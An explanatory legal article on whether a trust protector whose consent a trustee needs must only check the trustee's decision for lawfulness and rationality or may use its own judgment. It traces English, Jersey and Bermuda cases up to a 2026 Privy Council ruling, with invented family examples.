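# When a trustee needs a protector's consent: fresh judgment or a check for rationality?

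## What is a trust protector, and why would a trustee need its consent?

A trust protector is a person, other than the trustee, who holds powers over a trust under its deed. Protectors are a feature of offshore family trusts, which a family living in one country sets up in another, such as Bermuda, Jersey or the Cayman Islands, with a local trust company as trustee. Their most disputed power is in effect a veto, because many trust deeds bar the trustee from taking certain important steps without the protector's consent. The deeds seldom state how the protector should decide. From 2020 onwards judges in England, Jersey and Bermuda gave opposing answers, and the dispute went to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and several other jurisdictions.

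### One family's trust

In an invented example, Helen lives in England and owns shares worth £30 million in a company her father founded. She has a son, a daughter and five grandchildren. She signs a trust deed and transfers the shares to a trust company in Bermuda. Helen is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and fixes its terms. The Bermudian company is the trustee. It becomes the legal owner of the shares, votes them and collects the dividends, but it must manage them for the benefit of Helen's children and grandchildren, who are the beneficiaries.

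Helen prefers a discretionary trust, which lets the trustee choose who receives what, and when, instead of fixing each beneficiary's share in the deed. The trustee might pay for one grandchild's medical degree and give the others nothing that year. It has to consider them all, but it has no duty to treat them alike. No grandchild can insist on a particular sum, only that the trustee makes its choices properly. This suits a trust meant to last for decades, since Helen cannot know which of her descendants will fall ill, divorce or go bankrupt. But it also gives a great deal of power to a company she may never have dealt with before.

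She writes that company a letter of wishes, a non-binding statement of how she hopes it will use its discretion. She would like the family to keep the shares, and she doesn't want any grandchild to receive a large sum before the age of thirty. The trustee must consider the letter but may depart from it. Settlors can still feel strongly about their wishes. Binnington (2019), in *From Bishops to Blessings*, describes a Guernsey settlor who called a family property "the finest jewel in the jewel box" and hoped his trustees would sell it only in exceptional circumstances, at a price "such that the news will reach him even in heaven".

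### Why offshore trusts have protectors

If Helen's trust were in her home country, she would have less need of a protector, because she could act as a trustee herself, alongside her brother and the family solicitor, who both know the family well. The Privy Council judges Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)*, explain that a settlor who goes offshore usually cannot do this. The trustee will be a local company whose staff will rarely know the family well. A protector can make up for that. Sir Michael Birt, a Jersey judge, described the typical protector as the settlor himself "or a longstanding friend or adviser whose judgment he trusts".

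The family whose trusts came before the Privy Council added protectors after many of its trusts moved to offshore trustees. Gloster (2023) recounts the history in her judgment for the Bermuda Court of Appeal, *In the Matter of the X Trusts*. In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of the trusts. The beneficiaries lived in England and hardly knew the new trustees. By early 1991 the family and its advisers were considering protectors, and in the mid-1990s the trustees wrote them into 55 trusts under a plan called Operation Protector. Another 18 later trusts followed the same pattern. Some relatives wanted the family's trusted advisers to have some control over the offshore trustees, according to evidence whose admissibility one branch of the family disputed. The usual justification for having a protector is that an old family friend can fill the role, but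 the protectors now in office are Jersey companies that do the job professionally.

Briggs and Richards date the spread of protectors to the mid to late 1980s, while the parties before Gloster agreed that offshore trusts had used them for 40 to 50 years. On either account, protectors are recent compared with trust law, which is centuries old. This helps explain why so few judges had considered protectors' duties. Protectors remain rare in trusts based in the United Kingdom.

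### What protectors can do

"Protector" has no fixed legal meaning, so a protector has whatever powers the settlor conferred. Briggs and Richards list the usual ones. The trustee may need the protector's consent before it pays capital, and sometimes income, to a beneficiary. The protector may be able to appoint and remove trustees, or to block someone else's choice of trustee. The protector may also have a say when the trustee wants to add or exclude beneficiaries, give them information about the trust, or change its governing law. In some trusts, including those in the Bermudian case, the trustee also needs consent before it sells or votes particular shares.

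These powers do not make the protector a general overseer of the trustees. In *Davidson v Seelig*, an English case that Gloster quotes, the protectors had four functions: consenting to the trustees' allocations of property, removing trustees, appointing new trustees once both settlors had died or lost capacity, and appointing further protectors. The judge provisionally accepted that they had no wider power or duty to supervise how the trustees ran the trusts.

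A power to consent is also weaker than some other powers a settlor can give an outsider. The academic paper *Trustees and Third Party Powers* contrasts it with a power of direction, which lets the outsider give the trustee instructions it must obey, and a power of action, which lets the outsider change the beneficiaries' entitlements himself. A protector with only a power to consent can do neither. Suppose Helen makes her friend David such a protector. If the trust company proposes to pay £2 million to her grandson, David can stop the payment, but he cannot make the company pay the money to her granddaughter instead.

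The clause that creates this power is usually short. In the deed before the Privy Council, the trustees may not distribute any of the trust fund to a beneficiary "without obtaining the prior written consent of the Protectorate", meaning the protector or protectors. The next paragraph of the deed requires the same consent before the trustees sell, mortgage or vote shares in the family's company. Expert witnesses on all sides regarded the wording as standard. It prohibits the trustees from acting without consent, but lists no grounds for refusal and sets no test for the protector to apply.

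### Consent on behalf of others, and consent for oneself

The protectors in the Bermudian case are fiduciaries. A fiduciary must use a power loyally for others, and only for the purposes for which the settlor gave it. He may not profit from his position or let his own interests conflict with his duty. Briggs and Richards conclude that a fiduciary protector may not refuse consent to suit himself, or even to please the settlor, and may not withhold consent to a payment to pressure the trustee on another matter that does not need his consent.

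Other people hold consent powers for their own protection. For example, a landlord whose tenant needs permission to sublet can consider his own interests unless a statute or the lease requires him to be reasonable. In *Re Forster's Settlement*, an English trust case of 1942, the trustees wanted to pass capital to the children of a dead settlor's second marriage. That would have ended his divorced first wife's right to income for life, and they needed her consent. She was an enemy alien, and nobody knew whether she was alive, but the judge still declined to override her right to be asked. Gloster thought the case useless as a guide to fiduciary protectors, with good reason, since the wife's consent protected her own share and nobody expected her to weigh it against the children's needs.

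A more recent example is the trusts behind Longleat, the estate of the Marquess of Bath. Matthews (2026), in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, describes a 1996 deed that lets the trustees reallocate the fund among the family only with the written consent of the previous Marquess during his life and then of his son, the present Marquess. The son is also entitled to the income for life unless the trustees decide otherwise, so he has a personal financial interest in each request for his consent.

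The distinction between the two kinds of power is not always clear. In 2013 the Bermuda Court of Appeal heard a case about a protector who was also the trust's principal beneficiary and had refused to let another beneficiary see the accounts. Under the deed he owed nobody a fiduciary duty, but the court held that he must still decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. Courts can also remove protectors who neglect the beneficiaries' interests. A case note on Mondaq describes a court removing protectors who had failed to see the harm they were doing to the trust's sole discretionary beneficiary. One of them had a financial interest in the trust's investment manager, and the protectors had done nothing to manage the conflict.

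### How a court supervises a trustee

If the protector only has to check the trustee's decision, the obvious model is the way judges supervise trustees. Matthews (2026), in an earlier judgment in *Cator v Thynn*, traces this supervision back to a 1675 case in which trustees asked the Court of Chancery to guide and protect them. For a long time, trustees who wanted guidance had to start a full lawsuit, of the ruinous kind Dickens described in *Bleak House*. Parliament provided a cheaper route in 1859, and a simplified procedure still exists.

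The modern classification comes from *Public Trustee v Cooper*, an English decision of 1999, in which Mr Justice Hart adopted a scheme that another judge had set out four years earlier. Binnington gives the four kinds of case:

1. The trustee asks whether it has the power to do something. The judge reads the deed, or a statute, and answers.
2. The trustee has the power and has decided how to use it, but the decision is momentous, such as the sale of a family business. It asks the court to approve the decision before it acts.
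3. The trustee has the power but feels unable to use it, perhaps because it has a conflict of interest or because several trustees cannot agree. It surrenders its discretion, and the judge decides instead.
4. The trustee has already acted, and someone accuses it of exceeding or misusing its powers. This is an ordinary claim for breach of trust.

Lawyers call the approval in the second kind of case a blessing. Before giving one, the judge must be satisfied that the trustee really has formed the view that it should act in this way, that a reasonable body of trustees with a correct understanding of their powers could properly have reached that view, and that no conflict of interest has distorted it. The second requirement is the rationality test. Under it, the judge considers both whether the trustee took account of relevant matters and ignored irrelevant ones, and whether a rational trustee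 could have reached the same decision.

More than one decision can pass. If Helen's trustee sells the shares, it might divide the proceeds equally between her son's family and her daughter's. Another trustee might give more to the branch with more children, and a third might pay out nothing until the youngest grandchild grows up. A judge who would have waited can still bless the equal division. As Matthews puts it, the trustees need not have reached the "best" or the "right" decision.

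The Longleat case illustrates the test. The present Marquess's second son, Henry, is the genetic child of both his parents, but a surrogate mother in America gave birth to him. The trusts use old-fashioned definitions of family relationships, and the trustees' lawyers doubted that Henry qualified as a beneficiary. The trustees decided to give his father a power to add him. They could use the relevant power only for the father's own benefit, so in May 2026 Matthews first had to decide whether it allowed this. He held that it did, because the father would have less need to provide for Henry from his own money and would avoid an unfairness between his sons. The judge then blessed the decision because he found that the trustees had acted in good faith, that their reasons followed logically from the evidence and that the result was not perverse.

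Trustees do fail the test, often through carelessness. The Guernsey trustees who wanted to sell the jewel in the jewel box could not show when, or at what meeting, they had decided to do so. The court could not say that no reasonable trustee would sell, but it declined to bless the sale because it could not identify the trustees' decision. In a 2018 Jersey case, the trustee wanted to sell a London property, the trust's only substantial asset. The sale would pay the £120,000 in fees that the trust owed the trustee, but the trustee's application did not address this conflict of interest. The trustee had also taken no tax advice and had not explored two beneficiaries' proposals for financing repairs. The court refused its blessing. As Binnington notes, the trustee could still sell, but no court order would protect it if the beneficiaries later sued.

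Trustees apply for a blessing to get that protection, which has become narrower since *Denaxe Ltd v Cooper*, a case about court-appointed receivers. The English Court of Appeal based the protection on the rule that parties may not reopen an issue a judge has already decided. On that basis, a blessing covers only the issues the judge actually decided, and binds only people who took part in the hearing or had their interests represented there.

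Sir Michael Birt explains, in a passage that Gloster quotes, that judges hold back from choosing for themselves because the settlor picked the trustee, not the court. A judge who decided the whole matter afresh would in effect become the trustee. Judges also hold back because they see much less at a blessing hearing than at a trial, since there is usually no cross-examination or exchange of documents between opponents.

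In 2017 a Jersey court limited this restraint. It held that when a trustee seeks approval to litigate, judges should look more closely and form their own view of whether the litigation is sensible, because they know more about litigation than most trustees do. Binnington finds it curious that the depth of review should depend on whether the court thinks it knows more than the trustee. The reasoning also creates a difficulty for anyone who would hold protectors to the court's usual test, because a protector may well know more about the family than the trustee does.

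Neither of Sir Michael's points about judges obviously applies to a protector, whom the settlor did pick. But the settlor also picked the trustee, and gave the trustee the job of deciding. In October 2020, a judge in the Bermudian case approved in principle the trustees' plan to divide trusts worth billions between two branches of the family, although the protectors had already warned that they would probably refuse their consent. The question was whether the protectors had to consent if the plan was one a reasonable trustee could adopt, or could refuse because they themselves judged it bad for the beneficiaries.

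On 19 March 2026 the Privy Council held that, under an ordinary consent clause, a fiduciary protector forms its own view of the merits and may refuse consent to a decision that is lawful and rational. A settlor who wants the protector to check only that the trustee's decision is lawful and rational has to provide for that in the deed.

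## What would a protector do differently under each standard?

On 20 January 2021 the trustees asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda what the protectors had to decide. Their summons set out two alternatives, which lawyers now call the wide role and the narrow role, and allowed the court to find some other role instead.

### The two roles

Under the wide role, a protector exercises an independent discretion. He must take account of relevant considerations and disregard irrelevant ones. If a reasonable body of properly informed trustees could have made the decision, he must give that fact some weight, but he may still withhold consent.

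Under the narrow role, the protector's duty is to satisfy himself that a reasonable body of properly informed trustees is entitled to make the decision "and, if so satisfied, to consent to the same". He cannot refuse consent to a decision that passes this test. In an argument that Gloster reproduces, counsel for the family branch that wanted the wide role compared this task to a judge's at a blessing hearing and called it an adjudication, not a discretion.

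At first instance, Kawaley (2021) chose the narrow role, in the earlier of the two judgments called *In the Matter of the X Trusts*. His final order added that the trustee's decision must be "a proper exercise of the power" as well as a reasonable one. So a protector with the narrow role would have to refuse even a small, well-meant payment to a family friend who was not a beneficiary, because the trustee has no power to make it.

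The wide role includes this check, because a protector cannot properly consent to a breach of trust, however much he likes the proposal. As Gloster notes, a protector with the wide role would still have to consider whether reasonable trustees could make the decision. He must also decide whether it is good enough for the beneficiaries. He can refuse on that ground alone, but he must settle the legal question before he can properly consent.

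In *The Protectors' Power of Consent*, the barrister David Grant compares what a protector would do under the wide and narrow roles. A protector who would consent under the wide role would also consent under the narrow one. If he would refuse under the narrow role because the trustee's decision is irrational, he would also refuse under the wide role. The role changes the outcome only when he finds the trustee's decision lawful and rational but would still prefer to refuse. If he then consents because he wrongly thinks he must, or refuses because he wrongly thinks he may, his own decision is open to challenge.

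### One gift under five standards

The trustees' summons described only two roles, but a deed could give the protector a different one. He might check that the decision is lawful and rational, refuse only on reasonable grounds, judge the trustee's proposal for himself, decide jointly with the trustee, or decide afresh as though he were the trustee.

In an invented example, a discretionary trust holds £10 million for a family. The trustee proposes to give £2 million to Tom, who is 21 and wants to buy a house and start a business. A reasonable, properly informed trustee could give him anything from nothing to £2.5 million. The protector, Ruth, is an old friend of the settlor and would have given Tom £500,000. She should refuse a gift of £3 million under any of the five standards, but it is harder to decide whether she should refuse the £2 million gift.

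If Ruth's role is only to check that the decision is lawful and rational, she must consent, whatever figure she would have chosen herself. She can still have some influence. Kawaley thought protectors with the narrow role could stress-test the trustees' initial proposals and suggest alternatives. Gloster added that they could tell the trustees about the beneficiaries' circumstances and the settlor's wishes. Suppose Ruth knows that Tom has gambling debts. She can tell the trustee, and if it ignores her, she can refuse consent because it has left out something relevant. But if the trustee considers the debts and still reasonably decides to give Tom £2 million, she must consent.

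Kawaley also wrote that the narrow role would not stop protectors from refusing if they felt strongly that a plan was "seriously misconceived". This seems to conflict with his order, which obliges them to consent to any proper and reasonable decision. Perhaps he meant that the trustees would then have to ask a court to confirm that the protectors ought to consent. If so, Ruth could delay Tom's gift but not stop it.

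Some consent clauses say that the person asked may not unreasonably withhold consent. The phrase is familiar from leases, and Grant notes that a pension deed can limit refusals in a similar way. Briggs and Richards note that, as with a landlord's consent, the limit normally has to come from a statute or the document itself. Under such a clause, the main question is whether Ruth's refusal is reasonable. "I would have given less" is probably too weak a reason. She would have a better one if Tom had already lost a large sum in a failed business, or if the settlor's letter of wishes asked the trustee to wait until he was older. She could then refuse even though the trustee's decision was also reasonable.

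Kawaley discussed a textbook passage that comes close to this standard. It advises a trustee to go to court if the trustee reasonably believes that a protector's refusal is perverse. He saw this as a middle course between the wide and narrow roles. But he thought there was probably only a semantic difference between making the protector consent unless the trustee is unreasonable and making the trustee prove that the refusal is perverse. Tom's gift shows that the difference is real, because it is reasonable to give him £2 million and also reasonable to give him nothing for now. Tom gets the money if Ruth must consent to any reasonable decision, but he gets nothing for now if her refusal stands unless it is perverse.

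In the wide role, Ruth judges the trustee's proposal for herself. Sir Michael Birt described much the same role in the Jersey case that Gloster quotes. He held that a protector must reach his own decision, but that his discretion has a "narrower compass" than the trustee's. A protector may often find that he should consent to a decision because it benefits someone, even if he would have preferred a different one. So Ruth should not refuse merely because she would have given Tom £500,000 instead of £2 million. She should ask whether the larger gift is acceptable for Tom and the rest of the family. If Tom is sensible and enough remains for the others, she may well consent. If she believes the money would ruin him, she may refuse.

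Gloster thought this inconsistent. In her view, a protector with a truly independent discretion should refuse if he thinks another decision would be more beneficial. Grant wondered whether Sir Michael had found a "third way" between a veto and a review, and warned that it might be hard to apply. Ruth can't work out the exact sum at which a gift becomes unacceptable. But the idea isn't contradictory, since people often agree to a colleague's plan that they would not have drawn up themselves.

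The wide role can also be similar to a role limited by a clause that forbids unreasonable refusals, because even a protector with the wide role must act rationally. The difference depends on how strictly a court reads "unreasonably". If the court rules out only perverse refusals, the clause changes little for a protector who is a fiduciary. But if the court requires a solid objection to the gift, the clause stops Ruth from refusing when the arguments are finely balanced.

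If Ruth and the trustee hold the power jointly, they decide together what to give Tom, and Ruth isn't approving a decision the trustee has already made. Either of them can suggest a figure. They might settle on £1 million in two instalments, but until they agree he gets nothing. In 2020 an English judge described a protector's power as joint, whereas Sir Michael and Gloster both treated consent as a separate decision about something the trustee has already decided. In practice a joint power and a power to consent can look alike, and Grant describes a veto in a pension scheme as effectively a joint power. One legal difference is that when people hold a power jointly, one holder's improper purpose can invalidate what they do together.

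Finally, Ruth might decide afresh, as though she were the trustee. She would choose £500,000, so she refuses £2 million and would also refuse £1 million. Since she can only consent or refuse, she would have to keep refusing until the trustee proposed £500,000. Sir Michael said that a protector who will accept only his own solution exceeds his proper role and uses his power for something other than its intended purpose. A settlor who wanted Ruth to fix the amount would have to give her a power of direction or action instead.

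### When the trustee has missed a tax charge

Suppose the gift would also trigger a £400,000 tax charge for the trust, and the trustee took no tax advice. The total cost of £2.4 million is still within the reasonable range, and a trustee that knew about the charge could properly make the same gift. But this trustee was not properly informed, so Ruth can refuse even under the narrow role. Gloster lists three grounds on which a protector with that role may refuse: the decision is unreasonable, an improper process has tainted it, or the trustee has failed to take account of something relevant. *Momentous decisions in Jersey wishes taxes conflicts and protectors*, an article on the Jersey case, warns that a court may decline to bless a decision for the same reason.

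Refusal on this ground may only postpone the gift. The trustees in the Jersey case chose their distributions in February 2021, received UK tax advice after the court had adjourned the hearing, and confirmed their original decision in June. If Tom's trustee takes advice, thinks again and reasonably proposes the same £2 million, Ruth must consent under the narrow role but can still refuse under the wide role, because tax was not her only objection.

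### Information, skill, time and cost

The more freedom a protector has to disagree, the more she usually needs to know.

| Standard | Information Ruth needs | Skill | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of lawfulness and rationality | The deed, the trustee's reasons and the advice it took | Trust law, or access to a lawyer who knows it | Usually one review of the trustee's papers |
| Refusal only on reasonable grounds | The same, plus evidence for any objection | Ability to give reasons that a court would accept | Low if she consents, higher if she refuses |
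| Own judgment of the proposal | The same, plus Tom's character and the family's needs | Sound judgment about people and money | A further assessment, short or long depending on the decision |
| Joint decision | Everything the trustee has, from the start | Much the same as the trustee's | One shared process, which lasts until both agree |
| Fresh decision | Everything the trustee has, including the options it rejected | The same as the trustee's | Most of the trustee's work over again |

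Ruth needs the trustee's reasons under every standard. *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021), a note by the law firm Bedell Cristin, explains that the Jersey ruling entitles a protector to understand those reasons before deciding whether to consent. The reasons matter just as much under the narrow role, because Ruth can't tell from a figure of £2 million whether the trustee thought about tax.

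The skills each role requires are harder to compare. Briggs and Richards would expect a settlor who wanted only a legal check to choose people qualified to make one, such as specialist trust lawyers. Gloster had answered a similar point by saying that trustees also have to follow a proper process without being lawyers, and that both trustees and protectors can take legal advice. She is right that Ruth could hire a lawyer, but a lawyer acting as protector would find it much harder to get the knowledge Ruth has from knowing Tom since he was born. Under the narrow role, though, Ruth can only pass that knowledge on to the trustee, while under the wide role she can act on it herself. Professional protectors are likely to owe a duty of reasonable care and skill in either role.

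The parties in Bermuda disagreed most about time and cost. Counsel for the trustees argued that the wide role creates a long two-stage process. The trustee takes advice, consults the beneficiaries and decides, and then the protector makes enquiries, consults and takes advice again, perhaps with a shareholders' vote only days away. She accepted that a protector with the narrow role might sometimes need professional advice too, and Gloster agreed that this was a lesser task. Counsel for the branch that favoured the wide role replied that any consent requirement involves some expense and duplication.

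The protectors' own counsel suggested that they could fit their enquiries to the decision. For a minor proposal, they would ask only whether it was reasonable and whether the trustees' reasoning was unobjectionable. For a major one, they might also consider what they would have done in the trustees' place and how thoroughly the trustees had examined the matter. Opposing counsel objected that this had no basis in principle, and that the protectors would be adopting the narrow role whenever the wide one became inconvenient. The objection seems too strong, because Ruth can apply the same standard to a £5,000 payment for Tom's university books and to his £2 million, even if she spends an hour on the first and a month on the second. She remains free to refuse the £5,000, but she has little reason to investigate it.

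Nobody produced evidence of what the wide role costs in practice. Briggs and Richards call the extra cost a matter of speculation, and expect little delay if the trustee keeps the protector informed while it develops a proposal. They add that any extra cost would be small for trusts as large as these. The same cost would be a larger share of a smaller trust. If Ruth's advisers charged £50,000 to assess Tom's gift, the bill would be half a per cent of the whole fund.

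A protector can also save money if her review replaces a court hearing. Cooper (2021), in *Protectors Powers The Siren Song of the Narrower View*, reports that the first-instance judge, Kawaley, accepted this as an answer to the complaint that a protector with the narrow role merely repeats the court's work. Kawaley expected that in many cases the protectors' decision would make a court application unnecessary. Grant is more doubtful where large sums are at stake, because trustees will still want the protection of the court's blessing, which a protector's consent cannot give.

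## Why did the English and Jersey courts favour independent judgment?

Before the Bermudian dispute reached London, an English judge chose the wide role in *PTNZ v AS* in November 2020, and the Royal Court of Jersey did the same in autumn 2021 in a case about the Piedmont and Riviera trusts. In both cases, trustees wanted the court to bless a plan for dividing family wealth, and the relatives disagreed about the plan.

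### A new protector for four trusts

*PTNZ v AS* concerned four discretionary trusts that a settlor living in Monaco created in 2008 (date from Lindley 2021, *Protective construction*). English law governed the trusts, although the settlor had no obvious ties to England. The trustee was a New Zealand company, and the main assets were shares in Bahamian companies. The settlor was the principal beneficiary and the first protector. Soon after the trusts began, a deed of variation widened the protector's powers of consent. The trustee then needed the protector's consent to distribute capital, add or remove beneficiaries, or change the terms of the trusts. When there was no protector, the trustee could do all of this alone.

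Pizzuti-Davidson (2021), in *Trusts*, recounts that some beneficiaries faced allegations of environmental and criminal offences, and that a settlement and plea bargain required a payment of more than €1 billion. The plan was to fund this from other family trusts and reorganise the remaining wealth. The trustee would wind up the four trusts and pay the assets to the settlor, who would put €340 million into six new trusts, including two for children his late brother had outside marriage. A Jersey court blessed the plan in May 2017, but the trustee never carried it out. The trustee revised the plan in January 2019, some beneficiaries objected, and in March it asked the English High Court to bless both decisions. The settlor died sixteen days after that application.

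If nobody replaced him as protector, the trustee would no longer need anyone's consent. In October his widow and three children appointed a new protector, who gave notice that he intended to replace the trustee. But the deeds gave the power to choose a successor to the dead protector's "executor, administrator or personal representative", and Monaco has none of these because heirs there take over an estate directly. Master Shuman, a junior judge of the High Court, held that the heirs did an equivalent job and that the appointment was valid. According to the case summary in Law Journals, she thought the settlor would not have wanted a gap after his death in which the trustee could act without a protector's consent.

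Master Shuman then had to decide what the new protector could do with his veto. The parties offered two readings, set out in a passage that Kawaley quotes in *In the Matter of X Trust*. The first gave the protector a "power of review", so he could refuse only if the trustee was acting unreasonably or for an improper purpose. The second gave him "effectively a joint power" with the trustee, so he could refuse because he disagreed. Master Shuman chose the second, writing that a protector's veto is "exactly that and not a power of review".

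She found nothing in the deeds that pointed to a restricted role for the protector. Their history, including the variation, suggested to her that the settlor wanted the protector to control how the trustee used its broad discretion. She added that such control suited offshore trusts generally, because a settlor may have little reason to trust the foreign company acting as his trustee.

The variation is weaker evidence than it looks. It required consent for more decisions, but a settlor who wanted only a check on legality might also want that check to cover more decisions. Another clause, which let the protector use his powers even where he had a personal interest in the result, supports her better. A settlor who appoints himself on those terms evidently expects to do more than check the trustee's reasoning. But as Kawaley pointed out when he declined to follow the case, that clause makes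 it a poor guide to trusts with independent professional protectors.

The only authority Master Shuman relied on, according to Gloster, was *Re Forster's Settlement*, the wartime case about the divorced wife. The judge in that case had distinguished an earlier one, *Klug v Klug*, in which a widow who was a trustee of her husband's estate refused to help her daughter pay a tax bill because the daughter had married without her consent. The court ordered the payment anyway. In *Forster*, the parties to the settlement had said that the trustees could not act unless the wife agreed. She was not a trustee failing to use her own discretion, so the judge thought he could not let the trustees act without her. This reasoning explains why a court should hesitate to bypass a required consent, but it gives little guidance on when a fiduciary may withhold one. Master Shuman saw no need to decide whether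 this protector was a fiduciary, because he had said that he would act in the interests of the beneficiaries as a whole.

### Why later judges rejected the word "joint"

Sir Michael Birt, who reached the same result in Jersey, accepted that a protector does not exercise a power jointly with the trustee. Gloster, who thought the English decision wrong, said that the protector had "an entirely separate power". Even the family branch that argued for the wide role in Bermuda did not claim that its protectors held joint powers.

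The objection to calling the protector's powers "joint" is that only the trustee could pay money to a beneficiary under these deeds. The protector could only allow or prevent a payment after the trustee had decided on it. Master Shuman partly recognised this, since she also described his powers as "independent of the powers of the trustee". His counsel had argued that the powers were joint because they were independent. That is an odd inference, since people with independent powers each make their own decision. Master Shuman seems to have taken the word "joint" from the parties, who used it for any role that went beyond review.

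Describing the power as joint was unfortunate, because it made the wide role easier to attack. Kawaley thought that role would effectively make the Bermudian protectors co-trustees, and that anyone drafting so unusual an arrangement would have used clearer words. His objection is fair against a joint power but much weaker against a separate right of refusal, since a protector who can only refuse cannot propose a payment, choose who receives it or fix the amount. Sir Michael made the same reply more briefly, agreeing that the power was not joint but saying he could not see why that favoured the narrow role.

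### The Piedmont and Riviera trusts

WTLR's *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022), a Wills & Trusts Law Reports summary, describes the long family quarrel behind the Jersey case. The Piedmont Trust, dating from 2000, and the Riviera Trust, from 2010, were discretionary trusts for a father, his daughter, his two sons and their children. By 2010 the father and daughter had fallen out. They fought over the family companies in the United States and the trusts in Jersey, with the sons on their father's side. The father was the first protector of both trusts but retired from the role in 2014. After two rounds of litigation the original trustees were still in office, and in January 2019 a professional company, Rysaffe, became protector.

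By then everyone agreed that the trusts should end, but not on who should get what. After consulting the family, the trustees made a proposal in November 2019, but Rysaffe would not consent to it. Discussions continued after the father died in April 2020. In early 2021 the trustees proposed a different division, and Rysaffe consented.

The trusts held about US$42 million net. Each of the father's three children would receive a little less than $4 million, and each of the sons' six adult children a little more than $4 million. The daughter's only child, a minor, would receive about $5.5 million, and another beneficiary $0.5 million.

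The figures help to explain why both sides of the family objected. The daughter and her child would receive about $9.5 million between them, while the sons and their children would receive about $32 million. The daughter and her child said that their share was too small, particularly after UK tax. They would have received about $14 million if the trustees had divided the money equally between the three children's families. The adult grandchildren said that the two of them would receive too much. The daughter's child would get more than any of the six cousins, and more than an equal share per person.

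The daughter's side also argued that the trustees had a conflict of interest, because other beneficiaries might sue them over the trusts' UK tax affairs. It argued too that the trustees had paid too little attention to letters of wishes. The court rejected both points. Before the trustees made their final decision, nobody had told them of any adverse claim that might have influenced them, and they were free to decide how much weight to give the letters.

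The adult grandchildren argued that Rysaffe, the protector, should have asked only whether the November 2019 proposal was rational, as a court would at a blessing hearing. They said that Rysaffe was wrong to refuse consent on that test, and that its refusal led the trustees to follow a flawed course that ended in the 2021 division. Rysaffe replied that it had to reach its own decision in good faith in the beneficiaries' interests. The court therefore had to decide between the two roles to deal with the grandchildren's objection. Mourant's *The role of the protector with the power to veto* describes this as the first time the Channel Islands courts had considered the role of a protector with a power of consent.

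Sir Michael, a former head of the Jersey judiciary, sat with two jurats, the lay members of the Royal Court. They approved the 2021 division and found nothing wrong with Rysaffe's refusal in 2019, but criticised the trustees for withholding from Rysaffe their reasons for the first proposal.

### Sir Michael Birt's reasons

Neither trust deed helped, and counsel for the grandchildren could not find a case that supported him. Sir Michael started from an earlier Jersey statement that a protector's paramount duty is to act in good faith in the best interests of the beneficiaries. Like a trustee, the protector must decide properly and reasonably, "but he must reach his own decision".

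He then explained why a protector should not copy the court. Judges defer to trustees because the settlor never chose the court. But a settlor does choose to have a protector, and chooses which decisions need the protector's consent, so a protector who uses his own judgment is not intruding. The grandchildren's analogy with a blessing hearing therefore fails. This reasoning does not by itself establish the wide role, because a settlor could also choose to have someone who only checks legality.

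Sir Michael argued that settlors' choice of protector shows they usually want more than that. He asked why a settlor would appoint a trusted friend to assess rationality when a lawyer could do it better. Gloster replied that protectors are not always friends of the family, as the Jersey companies in the Bermudian case showed. She could have said the same of Rysaffe, which took office after years of litigation and was not the settlors' choice. But the meaning of a consent clause does not change when a new protector takes over, and the first protector of both trusts was the father, who knew the family well.

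Gloster's better reply was that a friend is useful even in the narrow role, because he can tell a distant trustee about the beneficiaries and the settlor's wishes. That is true, but a settlor who wanted only this could have told the trustee to consult the friend, without requiring the friend's consent.

Sir Michael also said that a protector who applied the court's test would be "almost redundant", because he would add nothing to the court's own review at a blessing hearing. This overstates the point, because trustees ask for a blessing only when a decision is momentous, and many decisions that need a protector's consent never come before a judge. In those cases a protector with the narrow role might be the only outsider who checks the decision. Counsel for the branch that wanted the narrow role described this as "real-time assurance of proper administration", and Gloster agreed. She also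 thought that the need for consent gave protectors practical control over trustees, even if the protectors had to agree to anything reasonable.

His more persuasive point is that under the narrow role, once the trustee has acted rationally and weighed the relevant facts, "the protector is helpless", however bad he thinks the decision is for the beneficiaries. Sir Michael gave the example of a settlor who does not want his young children or grandchildren to have too much money too early. One of them asks for a large sum, and the trustee agrees. A court is unlikely to find that irrational, but Sir Michael wrote that this is "just the sort of situation" in which the settlor would want the protector to be able to refuse.

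Sir Michael's wording causes a difficulty, because he said that the protector would be ensuring that the trust followed the settlor's wishes. In the earlier case from which he took the protector's paramount duty, the court had criticised a protector who regarded himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". As Briggs and Richards explain, that court held that a protector's first duty is to the beneficiaries, so he need only try to see that the trustee has due regard to the settlor's wishes. The protector in the example should therefore refuse because he believes that the money would harm the grandchild. The settlor's views are good but not conclusive evidence of whether it would.

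Under Sir Michael's approach, a protector still must not insist on his own preferred division. Rysaffe had not done so, since it accepted a division very different from the one it had suggested in an email in September 2020.

### The postscript

Kawaley gave his judgment in Bermuda on 7 September 2021. Nobody in the Jersey case knew about it until Sir Michael sent his draft judgment to the parties on 28 September, when counsel for Rysaffe told the court that the Bermuda court had decided the same point the other way. None of the parties asked for another hearing, but Sir Michael considered whether to change his mind and explained in a postscript why he had not.

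Sir Michael disagreed with Kawaley and accepted that he could not fairly distinguish the Bermudian case by its lack of an indemnity for the protectors. Kawaley had given that lack some weight, since professionals seldom take on major decisions without an indemnity, and the Jersey deeds did contain one. But Sir Michael saw no other material difference between the consent clauses.

Sir Michael also used the postscript to look more closely at the wording than he had elsewhere. In Bermuda, counsel for the branch that wanted the wide role had argued that "consent" ordinarily means agreement or permission, and that someone whose permission is necessary can choose whether to give it. Kawaley rejected this argument, but Sir Michael read it in Kawaley's judgment and found it convincing. He saw no reason to narrow the ordinary meaning of "consent" to an assessment of rationality. He admitted that the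 wide role made deadlock more likely, but regarded that as a consequence of the settlor's decision to require consent.

He gave little weight to *PTNZ v AS*, which he had not seen. He found it only "of interest" that the one earlier decision on the point had gone the same way.

### How thoroughly the judges heard the point argued

Critics of both decisions complained that the judges had heard too little argument, and in *PTNZ v AS* they were plainly right. Nobody with a stake in the narrow role argued for it. The trustee was neutral, so Master Shuman invited its counsel to put the opposing case, which he did, making clear that he was not adopting it. The point also came last in a hearing largely about whether the protector was validly in office. Counsel in Bermuda called the decision "no authority at all". Gloster added that Master Shuman had used inadmissible material to interpret the deeds,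 though no one seems to have objected at the time. The Master had cited, among other things, a witness's statement about the purpose of the consent power, whereas a court should interpret a deed from its words and the circumstances in which the settlor signed it.

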